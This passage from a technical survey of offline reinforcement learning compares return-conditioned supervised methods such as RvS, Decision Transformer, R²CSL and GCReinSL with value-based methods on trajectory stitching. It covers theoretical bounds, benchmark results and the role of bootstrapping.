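$$\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\,\big(e_{\text{data}} + e_{\text{model}}\big), \qquad e_{\text{data}} = \left(\frac{c^2 \log(m/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the old policy did, and $\alpha$ is now the coverage of the request in every state. The learner chooses from $m$ policies whose log probabilities differ by at most $c$, and $e_{\text{model}}$ is the square root of the smallest excess loss among them. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Because of the fourth root, halving the error from limited data takes 16 times as many samples.

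The best comparable bound for a value-based method shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but that algorithm can't run efficiently, and the bound for its practical version shrinks as $1/N^{1/5}$. A more important difference than the rate is that the value-based bounds don't contain $1/\alpha$, because they require the data to cover only the state–action pairs that the best policy visits. But they also require the network to be able to represent the result of every Bellman update, which is harder to check than whether it can fit the recorded actions.

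### Tests of return coverage and stitching

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested these predictions with a point moving in a plane. The data came from random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. In one version, the agent received a reward of 1 in the goal region but $-1$ in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal region, so positive returns were very rare in the data. Neither RvS nor Decision Transformer learned to get a positive return. When the reward decreased smoothly with distance from the goal, both did well, although implicit Q-learning (IQL) did better.

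They also built two datasets that require stitching. In the easy one, some trajectories go up from the test's starting area and others go from the left side to the goal. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed completely because its input includes the agent's history, and every trajectory in the data that begins in the starting area continues upwards past the goal. The hard dataset adds trajectories that go right from the starting area. RvS then did no better than cloning the best trajectories, so its earlier success came from copying the most common action until it reached states from which trajectories in the data led to the goal. TD3+BC, one of the two value-based methods, also struggled on the hard dataset.

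### Raising the request at every step

The simplest repair is to drop the consistency assumption. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, propose a method called R²CSL, which fits a return-conditioned policy as usual and also learns the function

$$f^*(s,h) = \text{the highest return-to-go recorded from state } s \text{ at step } h$$

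At test time the agent looks up this value in each new state and requests it. Suppose the run from A through x had earned 0.6 instead of 0. An ordinary agent would request 0.6 throughout, take x and repeat the mediocre action at M. R²CSL would raise the request to 1 at M and take the good action. Liu and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments the method does at least as well as any consistent request, and with limited data it approaches its ideal policy at the same fourth-root rate.

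But R²CSL doesn't solve the original example. The highest return recorded from A is 0.5, so the agent still takes y and never reaches M.

Learning $f^*$ is an ordinary regression with an asymmetric loss. In quantile regression at level 0.99, for example, the prediction is close to the 99th percentile of the recorded returns. The level must be high enough to pick out the best return when few records have it. In a maze test, Liu and colleagues varied the share of trajectories that reached the goal. When 10% reached it, the agent succeeded at level 0.95 and failed at 0.85. When 1% did, it needed 0.99. Expectile regression, a similar method with squared errors, can predict a return that no trajectory earned, and the policy then has no matching record.

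The table shows average scores on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets and on a medium-sized maze. QT is a transformer that also uses an action-value function.

| Method | Locomotion | Medium maze, diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| RvS, best single rule for the request | 58.2 | 0.2 |
| RvS with R²CSL | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| Decision Transformer with R²CSL | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| R²CSL with an action-value function | 85.0 | 48.4 |
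| QT | 89.8 | 59.3 |

R²CSL improved the locomotion scores of both policies, but RvS with R²CSL still scored below the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues reported for their own RvS. The main practical benefit of R²CSL is that the user no longer has to search for a good request. In the maze, which needs stitching from the first step, the purely supervised versions scored near zero until Liu and colleagues added an action-value function.

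They also describe a version that should solve such tasks. It goes backwards through each trajectory and replaces the return-to-go $g_h$ at step $h$ with

$$\tilde g_h = r_h + \max\big(f^*(s_{h+1}, h+1),\; \tilde g_{h+1}\big)$$

In the three-run example, the first run's label for x rises from 0 to 1 because another run earned 1 from M. The highest label at A is then 1, so the agent takes x and then the good action. In longer tasks, the learner recomputes $f^*$ from the new labels and repeats the pass. Liu and colleagues proved that after $H-1$ passes in a deterministic environment, the method finds the best policy that uses only actions the old policy sometimes took.

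### Conditioning on estimated values

A return label depends on how one trajectory ended. In a task that gives a reward of 1 only for success, the same state is labeled 1 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one, so the labels in a failed run don't show which of its states were promising. An action value is more useful because it averages over the outcomes that followed the action.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, use this idea for goal-reaching. Their method, GCReinSL, has three parts:

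1. A generative network estimates $Q(s,a,g)$, the discounted probability that the old policy reaches goal $g$ after action $a$. It learns from relabelled goals.
2. Expectile regression predicts the highest of these values among the recorded actions in each state.
3. A policy learns to predict the action from the state, the goal and the value. At test time, its value input is the predicted maximum.

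Lei and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the highest value in the data as the expectile parameter approaches 1. However, this is the highest value under the old policy, which may act badly later. If the old policy chose randomly at M, x would be worth only 0.5, the same as y, even though a better policy could earn 1 from M.

The estimates also have a problem on the three-run dataset, because the only run from A through x never reached the good outcome, so an exact fit to that run would give x a value of 0. Lei and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar pair of crossing trajectories and give the useful first action a probability of 1/2. That is correct for a single policy that moves randomly where the paths cross, but an exact fit to the two trajectories would give that action a probability of 0. Any stitching on such data has to come from the network generalising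 between trajectories.

In practice, GCReinSL did generalise. On the six D4RL mazes for a four-legged robot, it averaged 52.7, compared with 21.1 for Decision Transformer, 61.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL) and 72.0 for IQL. In the two medium mazes it scored 49.0 and 51.7, while Decision Transformer scored below 1. However, RvS had already done as well without value estimates by conditioning on the goal's position, which GCReinSL didn't receive in this test.

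A later method, *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the return tokens in a Decision Transformer with similar value estimates. It uses a normalising flow, a type of network that computes exact probability densities, and combines attention with a second memory mechanism. On a medium maze, the estimated values gave useful distinctions for 92% of the recorded state–action pairs, compared with 25% for returns. QHyer averaged 80.6 over the six mazes, against 63.0 for IQL. This IQL score is nine points lower than in the GCReinSL comparison, which reported each method's best score during training, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In an ablation, more accurate value estimates gave better policies, and removing the estimates gave the worst.

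### Whether this is still supervised learning

All of these methods minimise regression losses, but so do many value-based methods, which fit a network to the observed reward plus an estimate of the rewards that follow. The two groups differ in whether their training targets come from the data or from the learner's own earlier estimates. Using those estimates as targets is called bootstrapping. The next table shows how each method handles the three-run dataset, assuming exact fits.

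| Method | Bootstraps? | Choice at A | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | No | y | 0.5 |
| R²CSL | No | y | 0.5 |
| Conditioning on values estimated from whole trajectories | No | y | 0.5 |
| R²CSL with one relabelling pass | Yes | x | 1 |
| Q-learning | Yes | x | 1 |

In a deterministic environment, relabelling is value iteration that starts from the recorded returns. Liu and colleagues distinguish relabelling from dynamic programming because each relabelling pass uses only returns already known from earlier labels to be achievable, whereas dynamic programming needs the optimal value of the next state. The difference is small, because value iteration also starts from a rough estimate and improves it with each pass.

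R²CSL without relabelling and GCReinSL can still be called supervised learning because their targets never change during training. They keep the stability that made conditioned imitation attractive, but they stitch only where a good state lies on a path the agent already takes or where the network generalises. The relabelled version of R²CSL stitches by design, but a neural network's errors in $f^*$ would enter the next round of labels, and taking a maximum tends to select overestimates. Value-based methods have the same weakness.

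### When plain conditioning keeps up

Stitching matters only if the data lack complete good trajectories. The locomotion datasets contain many, and a value-based method can do much worse on them if rewards are delayed. In the delayed-reward tests by Omori and colleagues, CQL averaged 40.8 on these datasets, little more than half the scores of Decision Transformer and filtered cloning. On the two robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in 30% of attempts, about a third as often as the other two methods. CQL has to pass the final reward back one step at a time, while methods that use return labels do not.

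With ordinary rewards, the results depend on the data. Omori and colleagues report that *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that CQL did better than Decision Transformer on locomotion tasks but worse on robot-arm tasks.

Small datasets of good demonstrations also favour conditioning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared methods on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, using 25 human demonstrations. RvS and Decision Transformer beat TD3+BC, which was unstable, and Decision Transformer also beat IQL. The value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories. The value-based methods were also far ahead on the mazes.

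There is also evidence that large networks can stitch without bootstrapping. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compared bootstrapping methods with Monte Carlo methods, which learn values from complete trajectories, by training agents to move boxes on a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. With one box, a bootstrapping version of DQN succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, DQN failed every time too, often because it reached arrangements it had never seen.

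In another test, which stayed within familiar arrangements, the agents practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as in training. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method, by more than the difference between the two kinds. Because all the agents learned values and collected 500 million steps of their own experience in a simple deterministic world, the experiment doesn't show that conditioned imitation would stitch as well from a fixed dataset.

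*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar, partial success on fixed data. It trains a generative model to propose intermediate goals and tests it on the OGBench datasets that contain only short trajectories. The planner combined these trajectories successfully in several settings, especially when the goal influenced the proposals more strongly, but it didn't replace bootstrapping everywhere.
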